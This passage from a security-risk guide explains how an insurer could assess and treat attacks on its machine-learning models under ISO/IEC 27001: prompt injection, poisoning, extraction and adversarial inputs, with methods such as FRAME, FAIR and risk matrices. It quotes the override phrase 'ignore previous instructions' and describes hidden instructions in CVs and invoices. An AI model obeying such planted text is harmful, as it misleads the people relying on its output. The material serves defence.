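A language model has no equivalent gap. It receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A developer can label part of the sequence as data, and training can make the model more likely to treat that part as data, but nothing enforces the label. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the post with the CV example, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

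The post suggests thinking of the model instead as a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are inherently confusable. Security teams should therefore expect residual risk and distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

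This is a firmer view than the NCSC used to hold. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that the NCSC warns in its new post that the comparison itself puts systems at risk, because people who believe it may expect a similar fix.

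The argument arguably shows only that current models offer no guarantee, not how often attacks succeed. A model that resisted all but one attempt in a million might be safe enough for many purposes, and the post's wording allows for this, since it refers to current models and to what "may" never happen. But an attacker who can try repeatedly with almost no effort or expense will look for the exceptions, and an organisation can rely on a low success rate only if it has measured that rate on its own system.

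### Training on attacks, and what it costs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave normal and altered images of digits equal weight in the loss. Their network's error rate on the altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong.

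The drawback is clearer with harder images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows the averages for three tests in which the attacker may change each pixel value by a small fixed amount. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000.

| Test and largest change per value | Models | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on normal images |
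|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary model of the same design or, in about half the cases, a similar one. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of normal images correctly, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%. Even this most robust model, the strongest defence in the comparison, classified only 75.28% of attacked images correctly.

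These scores also depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an ImageNet model that correctly classified 48.4% of images under one standard attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. A score under attack is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist.

Raff and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether robust training is worth the loss in accuracy. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost through robust training, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better when *p* × *A* is greater than *z*. With an accuracy of 95% and a loss of 5 percentage points, attacks would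 have to make up more than 5.3% of claims, or about one in 19.

But a successful fraud usually costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *r* times as much, the same assumptions give this condition:

*r* × *p* × (*A* − *z*) > (1 − *p*) × *z*

With *r* = 20, the robust model is better once attacks exceed about 0.28% of claims. Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies avoid robust training, but they accept that one kind of error may cost orders of magnitude more than the other. Such a difference can reverse the recommendation. Two other factors favour the ordinary model. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and real robust models resist attacks less well than the rule assumes.

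They also recommend auditing a random sample of outputs, which gives an upper limit on *p*. If the insurer fully investigated 1,100 randomly chosen claims and found no manipulation, it could be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.28% of claims.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

For a given input, some methods calculate a radius and prove, rather than test, that no change smaller than that radius can alter the model's answer.

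In the linear model, the 100 weights of size 0.1 add up to 10, so if no input moves by more than ε, the score can't move by more than 10 × ε. The false claim scored 0.3, so the output stays "investigate" as long as every shift is smaller than 0.3 / 10 = 0.03. The attack succeeded because it used shifts of 0.05, which the certificate doesn't cover.

For a neural network, the developer needs a similar limit on how much the whole network can amplify a change. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the limits of ordinary layers usually gives a huge limit for the network and therefore a tiny radius. Developers instead build networks from layers that cannot amplify a change. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. It works with any model, but it needs many runs per input and its guarantee holds only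 with a stated probability.

Certificates cover fewer inputs as the radius grows. Among the earlier smoothing methods listed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the best on CIFAR-10, from 2020, gave a correct and certified answer for 69.8% of images when the changes to all pixel values added up to at most 0.5, and for 29.2% when they added up to at most 3.0. The paper reports better results for its own method and nearly ten times the speed. Networks with built-in limits are improving too. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

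The guarantee is narrow even when the radius is large. Brau and colleagues stress that it shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model confidently outputs "pay" for a false claim, the certificate guarantees the same output for slightly different versions of that claim. The guarantee also requires a measure of distance that matches what attackers do. A limit on pixel changes doesn't cover a large sticker, and a reworded sentence may be far from the original by any numerical measure but mean the same to a claims handler.

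### Filters, and limits on what the model may do

An organisation can also screen inputs before they reach the model, for example by cleaning up images or rejecting unusual ones. Published defences of this kind, like many others, have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that some defences only hid the gradient, which stops the usual attacks but does not remove the adversarial inputs. A supplier's test results therefore mean little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to defeat it.

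Filters for prompt injection have a similar weakness. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can express the same idea in many other ways. David C considers lists of forbidden phrases a poor defence. He is more positive about clearly marking untrusted text as data, which makes an attack harder but still possible.

The post puts more weight on limiting what the model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule is to reduce a model's permissions to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. While the insurer's assistant processes a claimant's invoice, it should have no more access than the claimant, so that it can't open other customers' files or approve a payment, whatever instructions the invoice contains. This is less convenient, because staff have to approve payments themselves.

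Restricting permissions doesn't help when the attacker only wants a particular output. Hidden text in a CV can work even if the model scoring it has no access to anything else, because the attacker only needs a high score. Similarly, an attacker may only need a misleading summary of a claim, or a "pay" output from the insurer's own classifier. These cases need a check that doesn't rely on the model. Staff could read the original invoice before approving a large claim, or the insurer could apply fixed rules, such as investigating any second claim for the same car within a year.

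Apruzzese and colleagues report that Facebook's spam detection combines several layers of machine learning and other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. It also doesn't respond immediately, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. The insurer could similarly delay its decisions by a day. Quarterly retraining may also help, because an attack prepared for the old model may not work on the new one.

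Attackers usually need several attempts, so records of the model's inputs, outputs and actions can reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools.

All these measures lower the likelihood or the consequences of an attack, but none removes the risk, so the register needs a residual rating for the risk owner to consider. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The insurer might therefore keep the assistant for summaries that staff check against the originals, but not let it change a policyholder's bank details in response to an email.

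## How can likelihood and impact be estimated?

Clause 6.1.2 requires a realistic likelihood and comparable results from one assessment to the next. The firm with the stolen laptops could count thefts in its own records. The insurer has no such count for attacks on its model. It may never notice that a broker has copied the model, and it can't tell a reworded false claim from an honest one until somebody investigates. Many published experiments measure how well an attack works once somebody tries it, but they don't measure how often people try.

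### Attempts and successes

The number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. A laboratory paper reports only the share. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also split the attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

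The method was designed for harm that people cause using AI, such as cyberattacks, but its arithmetic works equally well for attacks on a model.

Suppose ten fraud rings each file six manipulated claims a year, and the insurer's model wrongly outputs "pay" for 5% of them. That makes three successes a year. Suppose also that once every thirty years an attacker obtains the model's parameters and tries a white-box attack that works 90% of the time, which averages 0.03 successes a year. An assessor who compared only the success rates would rate the white-box attack 18 times higher, although the manipulated claims produce 100 times as many successes a year.

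Published success rates also need converting before use, because some count an attack as successful if any of several tries works. The poisoning experiments, for example, allowed 32 tries. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 works is about 95%. Real tries are seldom independent, because attackers learn from their failures.

The insurer has to estimate the number of attempts from its own records. Past fraud investigations give a lower limit, and the random audit that Raff and colleagues recommend gives an upper limit. To estimate attempts by brokers, the insurer can count the broker accounts that send far more queries than their business explains.

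A record with no attacks is limited evidence that attacks are rare. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, three years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. This assumes the insurer would have noticed every attack. If it would notice one in five, the limit rises to about five a year, and three years with no noticed attacks are compatible with the highest likelihood rating on the laptop firm's scale.

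### What surveys and incident collections can supply

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. They asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of AI-based workflows, products or systems, and 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then read the descriptions:

| What participants described | Number |
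|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach or improper access to data | 6 |
| Another kind of attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only 3.6% of the sample described an attack on machine learning. Even that may be too high, because two of the five reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants themselves doubted were deliberate. In the most detailed report, a case of poisoning, employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The insurer also relies on an outside labelling contractor, but its risk register so far includes only the scenario of a bribed annotator.

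The paper mentions "our 16% exposure" once, without explaining the figure. It is close to the 17.3% who reported any circumvention, so it probably includes more than attacks on models. Neither number is an annual rate, because the question didn't specify a period, or a share of organisations, because individuals answered.

The sample could make the figure too high or too low. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, whose members probably know more about attacks than most. But participants couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed, and the sample included some academics without industry experience, which the researchers say may have lowered the count. They found no link between exposure and an organisation's size, its industry or how long it had used models, so the insurer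 can't adjust the figure to its own profile. The survey also did not ask about prompt injection.

More recent collections don't supply a rate either, because Huwyler's 2025 incident sample and Anthropic's 2026 account of distillation include attacks but not the organisations that attackers could have targeted and didn't. The Anthropic case is good evidence that extraction happens on a large scale when the model is among the most capable in the world. It is little help in estimating the likelihood of extraction for a claims model that a few hundred brokers use.

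### Ratings from expert judgement

Without an attack rate, an assessor can still ask experts which attacks are easier. Bitton and colleagues did this with the analytic hierarchy process. Eight experts compared attributes two at a time and rated the difference on a nine-level scale. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to get similar data or to manipulate what a sensor records. A program turned the answers into weights and checked the answers for consistency. An expert who considers A three times as hard as B, and B twice as hard as C, should consider A about six times as hard as C. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them.

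The severity of an attack is a weighted average of its attributes. The experts gave the most weight to the access and knowledge an attacker needs, and less to the attack's impact and success rate. They considered the deployed model file the hardest to get. The highest scores went to adversarial inputs made with black-box access and to model extraction by queries. Poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker has to write to the training data.

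That reasoning fails for the insurer, which trains on settled claims, because any claimant can add to its training data by filing a claim. The expert ranking would therefore put the fraud ring's attack near the bottom for a reason that doesn't apply. The eight experts agreed strongly, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but nobody compared their ranking with actual attacks, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right. The score also mixes difficulty with impact, which clause 6.1.2 requires the insurer to judge separately. And with a weighted average, an attack that is impossible for lack of access still gets points for everything else.

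Microsoft published a simpler set of ratings in December 2021, arguing that security staff could adapt existing practices to AI and didn't need a new process. The framework adapts controls from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. In it, Microsoft divides likelihood into the availability of the model and the availability of attack techniques, and offers a table of ratings as a starting point. It rates likelihood and exploitability separately, but the two ratings are the same for every attack, so one column can hold both:

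| Attack | Impact | Likelihood and exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | High | Low |
| Model inversion | High | Medium |
| Inference | Medium | Medium |
| Adversarial inputs | Medium | High |
| Model extraction | Low | High |

The table therefore rates how easy an attack is, but not how many people want to carry it out. Microsoft recommends that organisations fill in their own version together with security architects, machine-learning engineers and the staff who test AI systems by attacking them.

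The framework's severity levels are harder to apply consistently. A model trained on sensitive personal data meets one condition for "critical" and one for "high". The insurer's claims include medical details, so two careful assessors could choose different levels and both cite the framework in support.

Microsoft's separate *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* rates extraction differently. Theft of a confidential model is "Critical", theft of a model Microsoft classifies as "General" is "Important", and theft of a public model is "Low". Microsoft uses this classification to sort vulnerabilities that people report to it, while the table is generic. An organization could still cite Microsoft for rating extraction either "Low" or "Critical", depending on which document it used.

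The classification is more useful for its method, which bases severity on the information involved and how the model is used. Poisoning is "Critical" if the model makes decisions about other users and "Low" if it affects only the attacker. Prompt injection is "Critical" if the attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to click. If the attacker only changes the output, Microsoft considers this a content issue and assesses it elsewhere. The same applies to adversarial inputs. A false claim that the model marks "pay" would arguably count as a content issue, although it is one of the losses the insurer fears most.

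### Scoring the controls instead of the attacks

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) works around the shortage of incident data by rating an organisation's defences. Each control gets a weight from 0 to 5 for how much it protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate weights for prevention and reaction. The assessor then rates from 0 to 5 how much the control matters to each asset, and from 0 to 1 how well the organisation has implemented the control.

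In their invented example, two controls protect the confidentiality of one asset. The first has a weight of 2 and a relevance of 2, for a product of 4. The second has a weight of 4 and a relevance of 5, for a product of 20. Their shares of the total are 4/24 and 20/24, or about 0.17 and 0.83. If the organisation has half implemented the first control and fully implemented the second, the asset's protection score is 0.5 × 0.17 + 1 × 0.83, or about 0.92. Multiplying each asset's score by its relative value and adding the results gives a total between 0 and 1.

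Because the shares always add up to 1, the score measures how close the listed controls are to full implementation. Another asset in the example has only one relevant control, with an availability weight of 1 out of 5 and a relevance of 2 out of 5. Fully implementing this weak control would give the asset a perfect score for preventing a loss of availability.

The method also doesn't estimate how often attacks occur or succeed, so a protection score of 0.92 can't go into the likelihood field of the register. The score can support the entry for existing controls, and comparing it from year to year would show whether they are deteriorating. Breier and colleagues add a cost formula in which moving a control from 0.8 to full implementation accounts for about 39% of its total cost. They chose the shape of that curve themselves, so the insurer should replace it with real quotations before making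 any decisions.

### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that rates the attack and the organisation's particular system together. A language model rewords a questionnaire to suit the system. Someone who knows the system then fills it in about one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The remaining steps are automatic.

**Feasibility.** Each attack on FRAME's list requires certain conditions, such as the ability to change training data or to see the model's probabilities. The answers give each condition a score from 0 to 1, and FRAME multiplies the scores. An attack with two conditions that score 0.8 and 0.5 has a raw feasibility of 0.4. FRAME calculates this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most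 feasible gets 1:

feasibility = (ln(*F* + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here *F* is the raw feasibility, ε is a very small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms on the list.

FRAME estimates an attack's success rate from a dataset of published experiments. If no experiment matches the system exactly, it accepts looser matches and gives them less weight. For example, if close matches succeeded 60% of the time and have a weight of 3, and looser ones succeeded 20% of the time and have a weight of 1, the estimate is (3 × 60% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 50%.

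**Impact.** The questionnaire also asks how serious each kind of harm would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. FRAME combines the answers for all the harms an attack can cause.

**Score.** Suppose the insurer uses a model to assess photographs of damaged cars. A claimant can alter the image file, with a feasibility of 0.6, or put a sticker on the bumper, with a feasibility of 0.2. Both succeed 50% of the time, and the impact is 0.8:

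- digital likelihood: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- physical likelihood: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- combined likelihood: 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.37
- score: 0.37 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.96 out of 10

FRAME overrides the calculation where an attack is impossible. If the attacker sees only decisions, for example, any attack that requires probabilities scores zero.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, used to score customer reviews, detect malware in email, steer traffic in a mobile network, rank images by quality, direct satellite beams, and judge whether products were relevant. For the review system and an attacker posing as a buyer, two kinds of adversarial input scored highest, at 5.984 and 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and model extraction scored 2.682.

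The developers who had filled in the questionnaires agreed with the rankings. Three experts in attacks on machine learning gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy across the six systems. For individual attacks in the top five, the averages were 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence. The experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinions and filled in the form as a group, so nobody knows how far they would have agreed independently. The test would have been better if they had ranked the attacks before seeing those answers. The ratings also don't show that attackers behave as the scores predict.

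The dataset is another source of error. A language model extracted the records from published papers, and when the researchers checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and more than 80% of the records concern attacks on integrity. Estimates for extraction or membership inference on a claims model would therefore rest on few closely matching records. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which probably inflates the reported success rates.

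### Problems in FRAME's formulas

The printed formula for impact contradicts its own description. It multiplies together 1 minus the severity of each harm:

impact = (1 − severity₁) × (1 − severity₂) × …

The formula gives an impact of 0.2 for a single harm of severity 0.8, but 0.9 for a single harm of severity 0.1. Shapira and colleagues write that impact increases with the number of harms and their severity, so the formula seems to lack a leading "1 −", probably because of a misprint. Their formula for combining digital and physical likelihood has the same structure and includes the "1 −". With the correction, a harm of severity 0.8 gives an impact of 0.8, and two harms of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Anyone who programmed FRAME from the paper without the correction would get a score of 0.74 for the altered photographs instead of 2.96.

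The rescaling of feasibility is a more serious problem. An attack's score depends on which other attacks are on the list. Suppose the list contains attacks with raw feasibilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01, and the assessor then adds a far-fetched one at 0.001. Attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 60%:

| | Raw feasibility | Likelihood before the addition | Likelihood after it |
|---|---|---|---|
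| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.62 × 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.77 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
| Attack B | 0.4 | 1.00 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 1.00 × 0.6 = 0.60 |

Nothing about A or B has changed, but A now ranks above B. If their impacts are equal, the insurer would now treat A before B because somebody added an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

The rescaling can also hide improvements. If the insurer made every attack on the list ten times less feasible, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and the rescaled values would barely change. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement for comparable results. The insurer could avoid both problems by fixing the minimum and maximum in its risk criteria and using them in every assessment.

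Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adversarial training. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate against the retrained model, so a score of 6.0 and a remaining success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the attack's success rate before retraining. If that rate was 50%, the formula would halve the score even if retraining had no effect. Dividing by the old rate corrects this and gives a new score of 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 3.6.

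The error could affect the paper's own example. In the review system, retraining lowered the top attack's score from 5.984 to 1.795 and moved it from first place to fourth. If that attack is purely digital, its original success rate must have been at least about 60% to produce a score of 5.984. The correct new score would then be between 1.8 and 3.0, and at the upper end the attack would still rank first.

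Finally, FRAME doesn't account for the number of attempted attacks. Its likelihood is closer to the chance that the chosen attacker succeeds after deciding to attack, so a review site with ten dishonest sellers would get the same score as one with ten thousand. The experts suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attack that needs many, but this concerns feasibility rather than the number of attempts. FRAME's questionnaire is still a good way to find out what an attacker would need. To get a likelihood in the sense of clause 6.1.2, the insurer has to multiply the result by its own estimate of attempts.

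### Putting a figure on the consequences

Impact is usually easier to estimate than likelihood because the insurer knows what its claims are worth. Breier and colleagues separate an attack's immediate impact from later costs, such as repairs, lost customers, lawsuits and fines. The estimate should include both, and the later costs may be larger. For example, if an attacker recovers medical details from the model, the insurer loses no money that day but may later be sued or fined.

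The answers that Grosse and colleagues collected help identify consequences to include. Participants who considered membership inference relevant mostly gave the resulting data breach as the reason. For model theft, participants mentioned intellectual property, profit for a competitor and the cost of training. For poisoning, they mentioned wrong decisions, financial loss and bias.

The impact of an attack on a model often depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Suppose an insurer's poisoned model approves 20 false claims a month at $4,000 each. The insurer loses $240,000 if it notices after three months and $960,000 if it notices after a year. The assessor should record the assumed delay in the risk entry, because a control that shortens the delay reduces the impact but not the likelihood.

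A leaked diagnosis harms the policyholder but may cost the insurer little, so a financial scale can understate the impact. The insurer can define a second scale for harm to people and use whichever rating is higher.

### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix combines a likelihood rating and a consequence rating into one level of risk, as the laptop firm did when it multiplied two numbers from 1 to 4. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised such matrices in 2008, and an example shows how they can go wrong. Suppose the insurer uses the laptop firm's likelihood scale and rates losses below $10,000 as 1, up to $100,000 as 2, up to $1 million as 3, and anything higher as 4. The frequencies and losses here are invented:

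| Scenario | Frequency | Loss each time | Score | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies the model | Once in 4 years | $120,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $30,000 |
| A ring poisons the retraining data | Twice in 3 years | $900,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $600,000 |
| Claimants reword false claims | 60 times a year | $20,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1,200,000 |

The copied model and the poisoned data get the same score, although one costs 20 times as much as the other. The reworded claims cost the most and score the lowest. The top likelihood rating covers everything above once a year, so two attacks a year get the same rating as 60. This matters more for models than for laptops, because an attacker can repeat a query or a claim at almost no cost.

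Multiplying the ratings is itself questionable, because a loss rated 4 is at least ten times as large as a loss rated 2 on this scale, not twice as large. The matrix can also hide the benefit of a control. If the insurer reduces the frequency of an attack from once in two years to once in four, the rating stays at 3.

One reasonable defense of matrices is that a risk owner, who has to approve the treatment, can understand one in a minute. Another is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence can support. Some of their faults come from badly chosen categories. The insurer could include likelihood ratings for "monthly" and "daily", make each category a fixed multiple of the one below, and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The sum would then roughly follow the expected loss. Murray and colleagues describe a similar framework for AI risks, with ten risk levels and likelihood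 bands tied to stated odds.

Finer categories reduce the errors but don't remove them. If each likelihood band and each impact band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

### Ranges for frequency and loss

An assessor can instead estimate frequency and loss directly, as ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature attempt to do this for cyber risk. FAIR divides a risk into how often a threat event occurs, how vulnerable the organisation is, and how much it loses. The assessor gives each factor a range, and a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

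For the reworded claims, suppose the insurer's experts are 90% confident in each of these ranges, which are again invented:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

Multiplying the middle values gives an expected loss of $19,200 a year. If the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples), the 90% range for that loss is about $2,000 to $182,000. The mean is then about $49,000, higher than the middle value because a few very bad combinations raise the average. The expected loss has roughly an 11% chance of exceeding $100,000 a year.

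The risk owner can compare these figures with the price of a control and use them to see where more evidence would help. For example, if an audit of claims narrowed the estimated number of attempts to between 12 and 21 a year, the 90% range would shrink to roughly $3,000 to $114,000.

A simulation can make guesses look like measurements, and Murray and colleagues concede that too little data exists to test models of the AI harms they study. They therefore ask several experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval, using a structured procedure based on the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's estimates and may revise their own. They also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If the insurer predicts 4 to 64 attempts and finds 200, it knows that its estimate was bad, but the same count would probably not show that a rating of "medium" was wrong.

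Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models also treat factors as independent or only weakly related. This assumption fails for the insurer, because a ring whose first claim succeeds is likely to file more, and a copied model raises the success rate of every later attempt. Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent such links, but they need many more estimates, and experts find it hard to supply reliable ones. Jackson and colleagues add that FAIR's designers assumed human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. If attackers start to automate, last year's range for the number of attempts may be far too low.

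ISO/IEC 27001 allows either method, and the insurer can use both in the same register. It could rate every entry with a matrix and calculate ranges only where the score is close to the threshold, where the attack can happen many times a year, or where the proposed control is expensive. It should write that rule into its risk criteria. Otherwise, next year's assessor may calculate ranges for different entries, and nobody will know whether the risks have changed or only the method.

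## Which Annex A controls treat these risks?

After rating its risks, the insurer chooses a treatment for each risk that fails its criteria and compares the controls it needs with Annex A. Annex A controls protect ordinary information systems, but many also obstruct some step of an attack on a model.

### The four treatment options

The insurer can modify a risk with controls, avoid it, share it or retain it. OWASP calls these options mitigation, avoidance, transfer and acceptance. Its example of mitigation is checking data more carefully to prevent poisoning, which the insurer could do by holding settled claims for a quarter before training on them.

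The organization could stop showing brokers the model's probabilities. Whether this avoids a risk or only reduces it depends on how the scenario is worded in the risk register. The change eliminates the risk that "a broker calculates the parameters from exact probabilities", but only reduces the risk that "a broker copies the model", because a broker can still do so from the labels in about 2,050 queries, based on tests by Tramèr and colleagues.

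These risks are hard to share with another company. OWASP suggests training and hosting the model with a cloud service that has strong security. The cloud company then does most of the work of preventing break-ins, but if it fails, the stolen claims still belong to the insurer's policyholders. A promise of compensation shares the loss more clearly, but usually has conditions. According to OWASP, Microsoft covers customers' legal damages over copyright in code that its Copilot assistant produces, but only if they have used its content filters and met other terms. OWASP also lists transfer learning, which means adapting a model that somebody else has trained, as a way to transfer risk. This seems to be a mistake, because a downloaded model might have a backdoor, which is a new risk for the insurer.

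The insurer can retain the risk of model inversion, since an attacker would at most reconstruct a typical fraudulent claim. OWASP also uses model inversion as its example of a risk to accept, for a model with no sensitive data.

### Which step each control interrupts

OWASP's guide to AI security, the AI Exchange, helps with the comparison because it states whether many of its controls are covered by ISO/IEC 27002, which gives guidance on Annex A's controls. Its *AI Security Overview* describes the guide as more than 300 pages of advice that represent "the consensus on AI security and privacy", though this is the project's own assessment. Contributors to the guide also supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

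Each cell in the table below names the attacker's step that a control could interrupt in the insurer's systems. The matches are judgements, and another assessor might fill some cells differently. Most titles are shortened.

| Control | Data poisoning | Inversion and membership inference | Model extraction | Adversarial input | Prompt injection | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 Threat intelligence | Using a new route into the data | Using a new query method | Repeating a campaign seen elsewhere | Using a new trick | Using a new hiding place for instructions | Blocks nothing until staff change another control |
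| 5.9 Inventory of assets | Changing labels that nobody guards | Finding a forgotten copy of the data | Taking an old model version | Rehearsing on an old version | Writing to a forgotten retrieval store | Lists assets but doesn't protect them |
| 5.19–5.23 Suppliers and cloud services | Planting data or a backdoor at a supplier | Reading data at the host | Taking the model from the host | Rehearsing on a stolen copy | Getting past the provider's filters | The supplier may disclose little |
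| 5.34 Privacy | None | Finding personal data in the model | None | None | Extracting personal data | Does not protect the model itself |
| 8.3, 8.5 Access and authentication | Writing to stored data | Reaching the query tool | Reaching the query tool or the model file | Reaching the query tool | Opening other files through the model | Brokers and claimants have permission |
| 8.8 Vulnerability management | Breaking in through flawed software | Breaking in to read the data | Breaking in to take the model | Breaking in to get a copy for rehearsal | Exploiting flaws in connected tools | The model's own weaknesses have no patch |
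| 8.10 Deletion | Getting known bad claims into the next training run | Finding records that training no longer uses | Taking an old model version | Rehearsing on an old version | Reading outdated documents | A trained model keeps what it learned |
| 8.11 Masking | None | Linking a result to a person | None | None | Linking leaked data to a person | Other details may still identify someone |
| 8.12 Leakage prevention | None | Receiving recognisable personal data | Copying the model file out | None | Sending data out | An ordinary "pay" output looks harmless |
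| 8.15, 8.16 Logging and monitoring | Changing stored data unnoticed | Sending many similar queries | Sending queries that cover every kind of input | Testing many variations | Trying tools repeatedly | Misses a single attempt or a rehearsal on a copy |
| 8.25–8.29 Secure development and testing | Getting a degraded model released | Using outputs that leak data | Using unnecessary interface features | Using a weakness that tests can find | Using tools the design doesn't need | Tests miss unknown triggers and new tricks |
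| 8.31 Separation of environments | Reaching training data from the live system | Reading training data from the live system | Taking the model from a weaker test system | Rehearsing on a test system | Reaching training data through the assistant | Settled claims cross the boundary by design |
| 8.32 Change management | Getting altered data or models into use | Using newly exposed outputs | Using newly exposed outputs | Attacking an untested version | Using new tools or permissions | Reviewers can't see a backdoor in the parameters |

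Several of these controls are designed to stop outsiders, but a broker who copies the model has a valid account, and a claimant can poison the data just by filing claims. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* likewise points out that authentication confirms who an AI agent is, but an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions still passes the check.

Monitoring can catch attacks by authorised users, but only if staff know what to look for. The guide suggests watching for a series of slightly different inputs for which the model's confidence rises, which may indicate inversion or a search for an adversarial input. Inputs that look random, or that cover the whole range of possible values, may indicate extraction. The insurer also needs to log which version of the model gave each answer so that it can investigate later.

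Separation of environments needs some adjustment for AI because, as OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* points out, AI development typically involves sensitive data. In ordinary software development, engineers normally avoid real customer data, so a company can reasonably protect its development systems less than its live ones. The insurer's engineers need real claims to train the model, so their development environment needs protection as strong as the live system's.

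### Vulnerabilities that have no patch

Vulnerability management (8.8) usually means learning about a software flaw, checking whether it affects the organisation, and installing the supplier's fix. This works for the software around a model. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that AI development environments contain ordinary problems, such as flawed open-source packages and exposed passwords, which standard security tests may miss.

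*Input threats* treats the weakness behind ordinary adversarial inputs as a natural property of a trained model, and a backdoor as one introduced by manipulation. If the insurer discovers a backdoor, it can go back to a clean version of the model, much as it would install a patch, but if it replaces a model because of adversarial inputs, the new one will have the same kind of weakness. Training on adversarial inputs helps against the attacks the developer chose to include, but the OWASP AI Exchange cautions that it may not work against new ones.

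If the insurer's policy is to fix serious vulnerabilities within 30 days, an entry for adversarial inputs would stay overdue, and staff would learn to ignore it or close it with the comment "no patch available". The insurer could instead give such entries a separate status, with a list of the controls that limit the damage and a date on which the owner must review them. A newly published attack or a new base model should bring that date forward.

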